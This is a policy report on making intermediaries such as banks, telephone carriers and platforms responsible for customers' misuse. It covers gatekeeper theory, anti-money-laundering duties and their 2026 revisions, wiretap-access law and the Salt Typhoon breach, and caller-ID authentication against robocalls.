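# Making intermediaries responsible for misuse: duties on platforms, cloud providers and toolmakers

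## What an intermediary is and what the law can ask of one

An intermediary is a company that is neither the wrongdoer nor the victim when someone else uses its product or service to do harm. Examples include banks, telephone companies, online platforms, cloud providers and makers of general-purpose tools such as printers. Many laws try to prevent crime by placing duties on these companies. For example, banks must check who is opening an account, and airlines must turn certain passengers away. Legal writers discuss these duties under headings such as third-party enforcement, gatekeeping and secondary liability (legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed).

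One fraud can pass through many companies. In June 2026 the FBI and Google disrupted Outsider, a Chinese service that sold, by subscription for $88, a kit for phishing, which uses fake messages and websites to trick people out of passwords or card numbers. *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* (James, 2026) reports that the FBI tied the kit to 3.87 million stolen cards and losses of $1.9 billion, and that the sellers coached customers in building scam sites with AI. *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the authorities seized servers, money and bots on the messaging platform Telegram.

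Someone who buys a kit like this still needs a lot of help, nearly all of it from ordinary businesses. The sale happens on a messaging platform, and a payment company processes the $88 payment. An AI company's model writes the fake shop page. A registrar supplies the web address, a hosting company rents out the server, and a telephone company or email provider delivers the lure. When a victim types in a card number, a bank approves the charge, and a cryptocurrency exchange may then move the proceeds abroad. Usually none of these eight companies wants the fraud to happen, and most know nothing about it.

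The law often acts on intermediaries because the criminal is out of reach. A fraudster may be anonymous, live in a country that will not extradite, have no assets worth suing for (be "judgment-proof"), or not fear a penalty that is rarely imposed. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, gives an early American example. In 1997 Congress made it a crime to wilfully share copyrighted works online, even without seeking a profit. But it did not give police and prosecutors the money or the priorities to match, and copying never fell back to its level before the internet. Outsider has also proved hard to shut down. Mascellino (2026), in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*, found it still producing scam pages in September.

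The companies, by contrast, are few and visible. They have offices, assets and often a licence that can be revoked. Laidlaw's *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (2010) observes that gatekeepers usually gain nothing from the misconduct, yet can be better placed than a government to prevent it because of their resources, information or authority. Direct enforcement can still be worthwhile. Roberts's *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (2026) reports that the sellers of EvilTokens, another phishing kit, were arrested in 2026, though the arrests followed an investigation by two companies. The law review article *Consumer Agents* (2026) recommends that policymakers dealing with a consumer harm first ask which market actors could reduce it, and keep direct regulation as one option among several.

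### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

The standard theory comes from the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, whose *Gatekeepers* (1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The main examples were professionals, such as an accountant who will not certify false accounts or a lawyer who will not sign off on a crooked deal. Such liability normally adds to the penalties on the wrongdoer.

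Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to the authorities, from gatekeepers, who withhold something the wrongdoer needs. What happens after a report depends on the authorities, but a gatekeeper's refusal can make the scheme fail without any prosecution. If an accountant refuses to sign, for example, a share sale may stop that afternoon, whereas a call to the regulator only starts an investigation. A duty to report is therefore worth little if nobody has time to read the reports.

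In practice the roles overlap. Zittrain's summary of Kraakman treats whistleblowing as one of three jobs a gatekeeper might do. The others are acting as a "bouncer", who turns people away on simple grounds, and as a "chaperone", who knows a client well enough to watch and influence their conduct over time. A telephone company with millions of subscribers can act as a bouncer but can hardly chaperone each of them.

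When should the law compel gatekeeping? Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain quotes.

1. There must be "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". Phishing from abroad fits. A wrong that ordinary fines already keep rare does not.

2. There must be "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives". Some firms police others for their own sake: a bank that has lent money against land may inspect the land for dumped chemicals, since pollution would damage its security. A hosting company that collects rent from a phisher has no comparable loss to fear.

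3. The gatekeepers must be able and willing to "prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers would prefer and whatever other suppliers they could turn to. One honest auditor achieves little if the dishonest client can quietly try another.

4. Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeepers to detect misconduct "at reasonable cost". Checking a name against a list is cheap. Deciding whether a stranger's message is a lie is not, and Zittrain doubts for this reason that online services should have to screen for defamation at all.

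Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, since policing duties can sour a firm's relations with everyone else it serves.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. It depends less on the gatekeeper's diligence than on whether the law also covers the ways around the gatekeeper. In the early 1900s, most share trades in New York took place outside the New York Stock Exchange, in brokers' offices, in coffee houses and on the street. A rule that bound only the exchange would have missed them. Federal law did not require every broker to register until 1983.

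Kraakman's list is a set of questions, with no formula for weighing the answers. "Serious", "reliably" and "reasonable" are all matters of degree, and the list doesn't include a way to decide when a large saving in cost justifies a small loss of reliability. It also began with lawyers and accountants, who know their clients' affairs. A company renting out servers by the hour may know little more than a customer's email address and card number, which makes the fourth condition much harder to meet.

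### Large firms as public enforcers

*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a change in who polices firms. Older gatekeepers, such as auditors, sell a support service to the firms they inspect, and a firm that dislikes the result can take its business elsewhere. Over the past two decades, American regulators have instead put the largest companies in charge of policing smaller ones. Van Loo calls such a company an "enforcer-firm". It is usually the client, or at least a crucial business partner, of the firms it oversees, so its threat to stop doing business with them can be devastating.

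Two banking cases show how the arrangement works and how it can fail. Capital One, a large credit card issuer, had hired an independent call centre whose staff departed from the bank's script by describing paid add-on products as free. Customers paid about $140 million for the products over two years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, faulted the bank's oversight of the call centre, not the script. Capital One had to audit its contractors on site, keep a right to end their contracts, and pay $25 million in penalties that it could not pass on to others. Citibank, presumably aware of that case, went further and reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls. But the telemarketers knew which calls would be reviewed and used a misleading script on the others. The regulator ordered Citibank to pay $35 million.

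Van Loo declined to endorse the model, calling it too new and too little studied for firm conclusions. An intermediary's leverage also depends on who pays whom. A bank can dictate terms to a call centre it pays, but a hosting company is paid by the phisher who rents from it, and it loses a sale each time it refuses a customer. In that respect it resembles the old auditor more than the new enforcer, unless it controls something the customer cannot find elsewhere.

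Political scientists use a broader term, "regulatory intermediary". In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017) proposed treating regulation as a relationship between three parties: a regulator, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary. The intermediary may monitor, advise, help put rules into practice or build trust, so the term covers more than refusal. It also raises a public-law concern that private companies do public work without the obligations of a public body when they decide who may speak, bank or travel. Laidlaw makes this argument about freedom of expression. Van Loo adds that regulators often create intermediaries' duties through settlements and guidance, without the public consultation that a formal rule would require.

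### A ladder of duties

Governments can require quite different things of an intermediary. From lightest to heaviest, the main duties are these:

1. Keep records. Some governments require telephone and internet companies to store information about customers' activities for a fixed period, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, note. The company need not look at the records unless an investigator asks.

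2. Identify customers. A bank checks a passport before it opens an account. This is the core of "know your customer", or KYC: a duty to verify who a customer is and, in stricter versions, what the customer intends to do.

3. Report suspicion. A US bank that suspects a crime must send the government a confidential suspicious activity report.

4. Screen or monitor. After a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Facebook told the agency that it sent questionnaires to outside service providers and audited some of them. Such audits could check, for instance, whether an app developer had deleted personal data when users asked.

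5. Refuse or remove. An airline denies boarding to a passenger who fails a specified check.

6. Design the product so that misuse is harder. Amazon's app store at first let children buy things inside games with no approval beyond pressing a button. Amazon later added a password prompt, but only for purchases above $20, and children could still run up large bills in small amounts. A prompt on every purchase would have closed the gap.

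7. Compensate victims. The FTC sued Amazon over those purchases, although outside developers had set the prices and kept 70% of the money. In 2017 Amazon and the FTC announced a refund programme.

When duties are ranked by how far the company must intervene, the lower ones often support the higher ones. An airline cannot refuse a banned passenger if it does not know who is at the desk. The ranking is only rough because it does not account for how much each duty intrudes on people. Storing every subscriber's call records for two years may trouble more people than closing fifty accounts.

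Compensation comes after a harm, while the other measures are meant to prevent it. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a study of the chains of companies behind AI products. They also warn of "many hands", where each of the many firms that contribute to a result can shift the blame. A law requiring compensation has to specify which of the eight companies in the phishing example pays. That company then has a reason to adopt the earlier measures without being told to.

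### Standards of liability

Lawmakers can require a company to take a particular step and fine it for failing to, or they can make it liable for the harm and let it choose its own precautions. As an example of the second method, Van Loo describes a drug company that is liable for its ingredient supplier's violations. The company isn't required to audit the supplier, but it has good reason to. In *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, Van Loo (2020) disputes the common belief that firms can escape responsibility by handing work to contractors, because in many fields large companies become liable when they fail to police third parties.

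How much caution liability produces depends on the standard. Suppose a hosting company has rented a server to a phisher, and a victim sues.

Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took every sensible precaution. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring warning signs that a competent host would have caught. A statutory "duty of care" similarly requires the company to take reasonable or proportionate steps against foreseeable harm, but it need not guarantee that none occurs. Under a knowledge standard, the company is not liable until it learns of the phishing page, perhaps through an email from the victim's bank. An intent standard is narrower still, covering only a host that meant to help the fraud.

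Conditional immunity, usually called a safe harbour, protects a company from liability as long as it meets stated terms. European law has long given online hosts this protection if they take down unlawful material after being notified of it. In the United States, Section 230 protects services from liability for much online speech, even when they have been notified and done nothing.

These categories can overlap. In American defamation law, a newspaper is liable for what it prints almost as if it had written the words, while a bookseller is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book was defamatory. The bookseller's standard combines a knowledge test with something close to negligence. A knowledge test can also reward a company for not looking. Strict liability has the opposite fault. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that it would deter online gatekeepers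 so much that they would block lawful activity along with the unlawful.

### Effectiveness, privacy and cost

Three measures can be used to compare duties across industries as different as banking and gene synthesis. Effectiveness means a fall in the misuse itself. Counts of closed accounts or filed reports are weaker evidence, because a company can close a thousand accounts while the same people open a thousand elsewhere. Such movement to another supplier, tool or country is called displacement, and where it is easy, Kraakman's third condition is not met.

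The privacy questions are what companies must learn about their customers, how long they keep that information and who else may see it. Nearly all of those customers will have done nothing wrong.

Duties on intermediaries burden both firms, which must spend money on staff and systems, and lawful customers, who may face delay, higher prices or refusal. Even an accurate check can produce many false positives (lawful customers flagged as suspect). If a host has 100,000 customers, including 50 criminals, and its check catches 90% of criminals but wrongly flags 1% of lawful customers, it will flag 45 criminals and about 1,000 lawful customers. If the host faces a heavy penalty for each criminal it keeps and loses only a small fee for each lawful customer it drops, it may well drop everyone the check flags.

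## Banks: customer checks and reports of suspicious transactions

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income. Criminals can manage without a bank for a while, but large sums nearly always have to pass through one. American law has therefore required banks since 1970 to keep records and report large cash transactions, and later required them to report suspicious payments and check who their customers are. Proposals for other industries often borrow from these rules, including the phrase "know your customer".

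### How the duties grew

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made financial institutions keep records of accounts and transactions and report every cash transaction above $10,000. Congress had heard that powerful people and companies were using hidden foreign accounts to evade American law, and that the lack of records helped insider traders and organised crime. Banks and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the Act. The $10,000 threshold has never changed, but inflation has cut its value to about an eighth, so the duty now covers much smaller transactions in real terms.

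In *Anti-Money Laundering*, a survey of the American system, Judge, a law professor, and Kashyap, an economist, call the history since then a "largely one-way ratchet". In 1986 Congress made money laundering a crime in its own right, mainly to reach people who moved money for the drug trade. Some depositors had learned to split large sums into deposits just under $10,000, a practice called structuring, and Congress banned that too. In 1990 the Treasury set up the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the banks' reports, analyses them for the police and writes many of the rules.

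Closer scrutiny of banks also pushed money elsewhere, so a 1994 law standardised the duties of money services businesses, such as money transmitters and currency exchanges, and made it a crime to run one without authorisation. Supervision stayed uneven. A bank's ordinary regulator also checks its controls against money laundering, but FinCEN leaves money services businesses to the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose oversight appears to be weak. FinCEN announced in 2013 that the existing rules also applied to cryptocurrency, but compliance seems to have stayed low for years, probably because FinCEN took little action.

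After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Patriot Act brought in customer checks that banks had long resisted, extended the rules to more kinds of business and raised the penalties. It also gave banks the rather different task of spotting money on its way to terrorists. Banks use laundering controls to find money that came from crime, but money for an attack may come from honest wages and have nothing wrong with it until someone spends it.

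The model spread abroad through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body founded in 1989, initially to deal with drug money. FATF publishes forty recommendations, and its assessors grade each country on its laws and on how well they work. A poor grade is embarrassing, and the weakest performers risk being put on a public list of countries under increased monitoring. Judge and Kashyap have doubts about these grades because the recommendations are not ranked by importance and the officials who represent countries at FATF are often deeply involved in the system they assess.

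### One customer's path through a bank

Suppose a phishing crew needs somewhere to collect the money it steals. It forms an American company that claims to import phone accessories and pays a local man to open a business account.

The bank first identifies him by taking his name, address, date of birth and identification number and checking them against documents or databases. Because the customer is a company, the Customer Due Diligence Rule also requires the bank to identify the company's "beneficial owners", meaning each person who owns at least 25% of it, plus one person who controls it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) state that the company should name its ultimate owners and not "nominees" or "straw men". But the bank learns who the owners are mainly from the company. Although it must verify the identity of the person named, it can normally take the customer's word that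 he is the owner. The crew's recruit can therefore name himself and satisfy the bank with his passport.

Until February 2026, the bank had to repeat the ownership check every time the company opened a new account. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an order now requires the check only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on earlier answers, and at any other time the bank's risk procedures require it.

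Next, the bank rates the company's risk based on factors such as its line of business, the countries it deals with and its expected turnover. The rating determines how closely the bank will watch the account. An importer of phone accessories expecting a turnover of a few thousand dollars a month would probably get a low rating.

Software then compares the account's activity with fixed rules and with what the customer led the bank to expect. Suppose that within weeks, sixty strangers in twenty states have paid the company, and it sends the balance to a cryptocurrency exchange every evening. The bank would expect an importer to be paying suppliers, so the software raises an alert. An employee then investigates, perhaps by asking the company for invoices. Many alerts end at this stage because the employee finds an innocent explanation.

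A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal proceeds, evades the Bank Secrecy Act or has no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days from spotting the activity to file, and it must not tell the customer that it has filed. The report goes into a FinCEN database that investigators can search.

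Filing a report does not oblige the bank to stop the payments, so the money may be abroad before any official opens the report. In Kraakman's terms, the bank is acting as a whistleblower, not a gatekeeper. The bank can also close the account, and often does, because a suspicious customer is a legal risk. The report may not help anyone until a detective on another case searches for the recruit's name two years later.

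Regulators enforce these duties largely by examining a firm's anti-laundering programme, meaning its policies, staff, software and records. Penalties can be very large. In November 2023 Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, reached a $3.4 billion settlement with FinCEN and other agencies, which accused it of wilful failures. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). UBS had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case, but the problem apparently continued.

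### Reports filed and reports used

Financial institutions filed just over 60,000 SARs in 1996, 280,000 in 2002, 1.7 million in 2014 and 3.6 million in 2022, or nearly 10,000 a day. New duties on businesses other than banks account for part of the growth, but banks also file at much higher rates than before. Judge and Kashyap could not tell from the available data whether fraud had grown, software had become better at finding it, or banks were filing weak reports to protect themselves.

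How many of the reports anyone uses is harder to establish, partly because the law restricts what investigators may disclose about them. The best evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, which surveyed a sample of more than 5,000 staff at six federal agencies about their work from 2015 to 2018. About 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in existing investigations, and at every agency a majority had used them to start or assist new ones. But the survey didn't measure what share of the reports was used, so most of the 3.6 million might go unread even if every agent searched the database once a month.

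An IRS figure is open to a similar doubt. Over three years, more than 83% of the criminal investigations that the IRS recommended for prosecution had a main suspect with a related filing under the Act. But the filings include routine reports of cash transactions, and a shopkeeper who banks a lot of cash will have some of those whether or not they led the IRS to him.

Reports can also be useful in bulk, because they show patterns that no single bank could see. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports on investment scams run from overseas centres, which together described about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. Guidance to banks also appears to help. In 2022 FinCEN narrowed 7,000 filings to 454 that concerned Russian oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions. Most of these referred to earlier FinCEN alerts that told banks what to look for.

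### The "crying wolf" model

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explained why banks might report too many transactions. In the model, a bank sees stronger or weaker signs that a transaction is criminal but never knows for certain. The government can fine the bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be laundering. The bank's only loss from a useless report is the effort of filing it.

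Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is laundering, *F* the fine for failing to report it and *c* the cost of filing. In this simplified version, the bank does best to file whenever the expected fine, *pF*, is greater than *c*, or equivalently whenever *p* is greater than *c/F*. Raising the fine therefore lowers the probability of laundering above which the bank should file.

Suppose filing a report costs $100 and a bank has 10,000 unusual transactions. The probability of laundering is 50% in 100 of them and 0.1% in the other 9,900. With a fine of $10,000, the bank reports transactions above a 1% probability, so it files only the 100 strong cases, of which about 50 are crimes. With a fine of $1 million, the threshold drops to 0.01% and the bank reports all 10,000, of which about 60 are crimes. If investigators have time for only 100 cases and cannot tell strong reports from weak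 ones, the larger fine reduces the number of launderers they find from about 50 to fewer than one on average.

Abolishing the fine would not help, because the bank would then have little reason to monitor its customers. Takáts suggested lowering the fine and charging banks a fee for each report, which would raise *c* and make them be selective about what they report.

How well the model describes reality depends on whether investigators can pick out the useful reports. It fits an office that reads reports one at a time better than a detective who searches them by name, because a million irrelevant reports barely hinder such a search and even a weak report may contain an address the detective needs. Judge and Kashyap think the limited evidence suggests that the volume of reports may have become counterproductive, but they allow that better technology could extract something useful from faint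 signals.

### How much criminal money the system stops

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) is perhaps the harshest well-known assessment. Pol estimated that the authorities intercept about 0.1% of criminal funds, and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the amount recovered. If both figures were right, compliance would cost the equivalent of at least a tenth of all criminal funds.

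Pol warned that the data behind such estimates are poor. Governments can count what they seize, but nobody can observe the total proceeds of crime, so the percentage depends on a guess. Judge and Kashyap give two other estimates: 0.2% from the United Nations drugs and crime office in 2011, and 1.1% from the European police agency Europol in 2016. The highest estimate is eleven times the lowest, but even the highest implies that criminals keep nearly 99% of the money.

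A system that intercepts little criminal money may still deter crime. Suppose criminals in some country make $100 billion a year and the police seize 1%, or $1 billion. Better bank checks then make crime less rewarding, and proceeds fall to $10 billion. If the police still seize 1%, the sum seized falls to $100 million. Judged by either the rate or the sum, the reform would look like a failure or at best a waste of money, even though it cut criminal proceeds by 90%. Conversely, a weak system may seize large sums if there is a lot of crime.

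This objection weakens Pol's figure as a measure of results, but it is not evidence that deterrence has worked, because nobody knows how much crime there would have been without the rules. Banks and regulators also appear to have missed a great deal. From 2009 onwards, more than 100,000 taxpayers disclosed secret offshore accounts to the IRS in return for reduced penalties, and paid over $11 billion in tax, interest and penalties. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 leaked FinCEN documents, most of them SARs, which revealed serious deficiencies at five of the largest global banks.

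Judge and Kashyap nevertheless think the system is clearly better than having none. Without it, they argue, police work would cost more and catch fewer people. The customer checks also made it easier to apply sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when an international task force blocked or froze more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets. But they find that the system falls far short of what it could achieve. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar showing that prosecutors in the 1990s often added laundering charges to minor drug offences, which lengthened the sentences of low-level offenders.

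Much of the shortfall arises because launderers can avoid banks by using property, jewellery, casinos, false trade invoices or cryptocurrency. They tend to pick whatever moves large sums quickly and cheaply with little risk, so spending more on the best-guarded route achieves little while a less guarded one stays open. Judge and Kashyap would put resources into the least guarded route first, and they point to the years in which regulators let the large cryptocurrency exchanges grow before acting against them.

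They also suspect that banks spend too much of the money and FinCEN too little. An often-cited survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, estimated that compliance cost American banks over $45 billion in 2022. FinCEN's budget that year was under $200 million. Because the government pays for so little of the work, it has a strong incentive to ask banks for more, even where another dollar would do more good if spent on FinCEN's own analysts or databases.

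### Effectiveness, liberty and inclusion

Beyond a certain point, better organisation is not enough. Judge and Kashyap describe a "trilemma", a conflict between catching illicit money, protecting civil liberties and giving everyone access to financial services. If the government could watch every payment, it might catch many launderers and still let everyone have an account, but nobody would have any financial privacy. The United States and other advanced economies make the opposite choice with cash. They keep it even though it helps criminals, partly because people value being able to pay without leaving a trace.

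Remittances, the money that migrants send home, show how customer checks can conflict with access to banking. Some families and even some national economies depend on remittances, but they can also hide laundering or pay for terrorism. A bank may earn only a few dollars in fees from each sender, far less than it would cost to investigate the sender properly. The bank's cheapest response is to stop serving a country altogether, and that country's migrants may lose the service without anyone in government having decided that they should.

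For this reason Judge and Kashyap want elected bodies and courts, not technical officials, to decide where such lines fall. In practice the Treasury makes most of these decisions. Judge and Kashyap argue that where two methods would serve the same purpose, the government should choose the one that intrudes less and excludes fewer people, and that much can be improved before the three aims conflict. They do not claim that there is a formula for weighing a prosecution against a lost account or a loss of privacy.

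### The changes of 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration began to loosen several of these duties. On 7 April, FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-laundering programmes (FinCEN, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In FinCEN's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork". The proposal would let banks move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones, and would set the first standard for an effective programme.

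Under the proposal, regulators would treat the design of a bank's programme separately from how the bank runs it. Once a bank had set up its programme properly, regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the April proposal, put forward a matching one in July, under which it would focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

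In Takáts's model, this amounts to cutting the expected fine for a single missed report, so banks should file fewer weak reports, though they might also monitor less. To count as "effective", a bank would need reasonably designed policies and controls that give the police highly useful information, but it would not have to show that laundering had fallen. Both proposals were still awaiting final rules when Morrison Foerster reviewed them in late October.

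A further proposal, dated 17 November, would change the Customer Due Diligence Rule in three ways, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). It would write the February relief from repeated ownership checks into the regulation. It would confirm that banks may ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. It would also stop banks from accepting a taxpayer number, which people without a Social Security number can obtain, in place of a Social Security number when identifying an owner.

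The FDIC (2026), the agency that insures bank deposits, welcomed the proposal as a way to focus on the greatest threats. WilmerHale saw little value in repeatedly collecting the same ownership details. But it advised banks to be careful with the immigration questions, because a later administration, Congress or a state might ask why the banks had raised them and whether the answers had gone to immigration officers. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so this rule is not final either. In the same month, FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border transfers and to cover cryptocurrency, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports.

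The only major change to become final exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. Since January 2024 the Corporate Transparency Act had required most small companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were. This duty was separate from the bank's duty to ask, and would have given investigators a second source to compare with what a customer had told its bank. FinCEN suspended the duty for American companies in March 2025, and a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 made the exemption permanent. Only certain foreign companies registered in the United States must still report, and they need not name owners who are "US persons", broadly American citizens and residents.

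According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a critical commentary, FinCEN originally planned to cover 32 million companies, but the narrower rule reaches an estimated 11,667 foreign ones a year. American companies had already filed about 15 million reports. FinCEN plans to delete the information on US persons, citing privacy, data security and public trust. This argument has merit, since a government database of company owners is a target for thieves. But the phishing crew's phone accessories company, formed in the United States, now has to tell only its bank who owns it.

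FATF (2026) assessed the American system during a visit in March and published its evaluation on 1 December. The United States did well on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness, including financial intelligence and sanctions. It received the lowest grade for transparency of ownership, as it had in 2016. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) had raised the country's rating on the related recommendation about company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant, but the new evaluation lowered it to partially compliant. The other low grade was for supervision outside finance. Lawyers and accountants, the original subjects of Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers, still do not have all the duties that banks have. Pycraft reports that the United States has three years to complete FATF's priority actions, which include removing the exemption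 for US persons that FinCEN has just made permanent.

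## Telephone companies: wiretap access and blocking of scam calls

American telephone companies have two duties to help the state fight crime. A 1994 law requires them to build their networks so that the police can carry out lawful wiretaps. Since 2021, they have also had to help stop illegal robocalls, the automated calls that often carry scams. Each company must vouch for the customer or company that handed it a call, and a company that vouches carelessly can lose its connection to all the others.

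### Building a network the police can tap

On old copper networks, an investigator with a court order could attach equipment to a suspect's line. Digital switching and mobile phones made that harder. Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the law was meant to preserve police's ability to conduct surveillance as technology changed.

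Section 103 of the Act, reprinted in govinfo's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2018), sets out the main duty. When the police have a court order or other legal authority, a carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications quickly and let the government intercept them. It must also supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, and deliver both to a place outside its own premises. The subscriber must not notice, and other people's calls must stay private. The Act generally does not make carriers decrypt what customers have encrypted themselves, which is one origin of later disputes over encrypted messages.

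This is an unusual design duty. Unlike a password prompt in an app store, which makes misuse harder, a wiretap system only helps the police listen to a criminal's calls.

Congress authorised $500 million for the fiscal years 1995 to 1998, according to the text of the law on govinfo. Who paid depended on the age of the equipment. Under the same text, a carrier did not have to modify equipment it had installed by 1 January 1995 unless the Attorney General agreed to pay all reasonable costs or the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded the equipment. If the carrier asked for payment and the Attorney General did not agree, the old equipment counted as compliant until it was replaced, according to the provision reproduced in OpenJurist's *47 USC 1008*.

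For newer equipment, carriers normally paid the cost of compliance. But a carrier could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator, to find that compliance was not reasonably achievable. If the FCC agreed, the Attorney General had to pay the extra cost or forgo compliance, according to the text on CounselStack.

If modifying an old telephone switch cost $2 million, the government had to decide whether tapping calls through it was worth $2 million of its own money. It faces no such choice when it asks banks for more reports. This limit on wiretap access weakened as carriers replaced their old switches, because the cost of access then became part of the price of a new network.

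### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the press reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into American telephone companies. Pallardy (2024), in *China Penetrated US Telecom Providers to Snoop on Wiretapping Systems*, named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and reported that the group might have reached the systems used for court-authorised wiretaps. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency later confirmed a "broad and significant" espionage campaign. According to teiss' *FBI, CISA confirm China-linked cyber espionage targeting US telecoms, government*, the intruders took customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of some government personnel.

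In early December 2024 an American security agency said that at least eight communications companies had been breached, and the White House soon raised the count to at least nine. Daily Security Review's *Salt Typhoon Breach Exposes U.S. Telecom Wiretap Systems* cites a *Washington Post* report that the group obtained records of who contacted whom, and when, for over a million users. The FBI has since found that the campaign reached more than 80 countries and also affected government, transport, hotel and military networks, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*.

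Whether the 1994 law is to blame depends on how the intruders got in. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argued in *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) that the law had created a weakness experts had long warned about. EPIC (2025) went further, stating that the hack succeeded by exploiting the wiretap system the law required. But according to a security blog's summary of the public reporting, trackr.live's *Salt Typhoon and the Carrier Trust Collapse* (2026), the intruders first compromised routers at the edge of the carriers' networks, then established themselves in other network equipment, and only then reached the wiretap systems.

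If that account is right, the intruders did not get in through the wiretap systems, and the break-ins could have happened without the law. But the law made them more damaging, because it had required every carrier to keep a system that could pick out one person's calls without that person noticing. A foreign spy can use such a system as well as the police can, and may also learn from it which people the government is watching.

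Security rules have not clearly tightened since. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the 1994 Act obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. The industry objected, and the FCC withdrew the ruling that November. According to trackr.live, as of late May 2026 none of the largest carriers had publicly confirmed that it had fully removed the intruders, or said exactly what they took.

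### How a carrier signs a call

The duty to stop robocalls began with a different weakness. A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone, a trick known as spoofing, so a fraudster can seem to be ringing from the victim's own bank. The TRACED Act of 2019 told the FCC to make carriers adopt a system for authenticating caller ID, called STIR/SHAKEN, by 30 June 2021. It works only on networks that use internet protocol (IP), the method that carries internet traffic. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, explains how it works:

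1. The carrier that puts the call onto the IP network considers what it knows about the customer and the customer's right to use the number.

2. It records the number, its own identity and a grade for its knowledge (an "attestation") in a small digital token, which it signs with a secret key.

3. The token travels with the message that sets up the call, through any carriers in between.

4. The receiving carrier uses a matching public key to check that the signature is genuine.

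5. The receiving carrier can then deliver, label or block the call. Most of these decisions also depend on software that looks for suspicious calling patterns.

There are three grades. An A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified that link. A C means it cannot vouch for either, usually because the call came from another network, such as a foreign one.

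Even a correct A grade shows only that the number is not spoofed, so a fraudster who rents a number under a real name may qualify for one. The receiving carrier can check the signature but not whether the grade was justified. Lingo Telecom, for example, gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Joe Biden. The signatures were valid, but Lingo had not properly checked its customer.

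### Cutting off a carrier

A carrier needs a digital certificate to sign calls, and an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, decides who may obtain one. The authority can expel a carrier that gives calls false grades, but the FCC found that it had never permanently expelled any carrier on its own initiative, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. But ATIS (2026), the standards organisation that hosts the authority, reports that FCC enforcement and other orders led to many removals and additions in 2025.

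The FCC can impose a stronger sanction by removing a carrier from its Robocall Mitigation Database. It has run the database since 2021, and every carrier must file an entry that identifies it and describes how it prevents illegal calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts over 11,000 filings. Carriers may accept calls directly only from other carriers that are listed. If the FCC removes a carrier, the rest must refuse its traffic, and its customers can no longer reach most American phones.

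This is gatekeeping in Kraakman's sense, with the whole industry refusing to cooperate at once. But the sanction is blunt, because it cuts off a carrier's lawful customers as well as the fraudsters.

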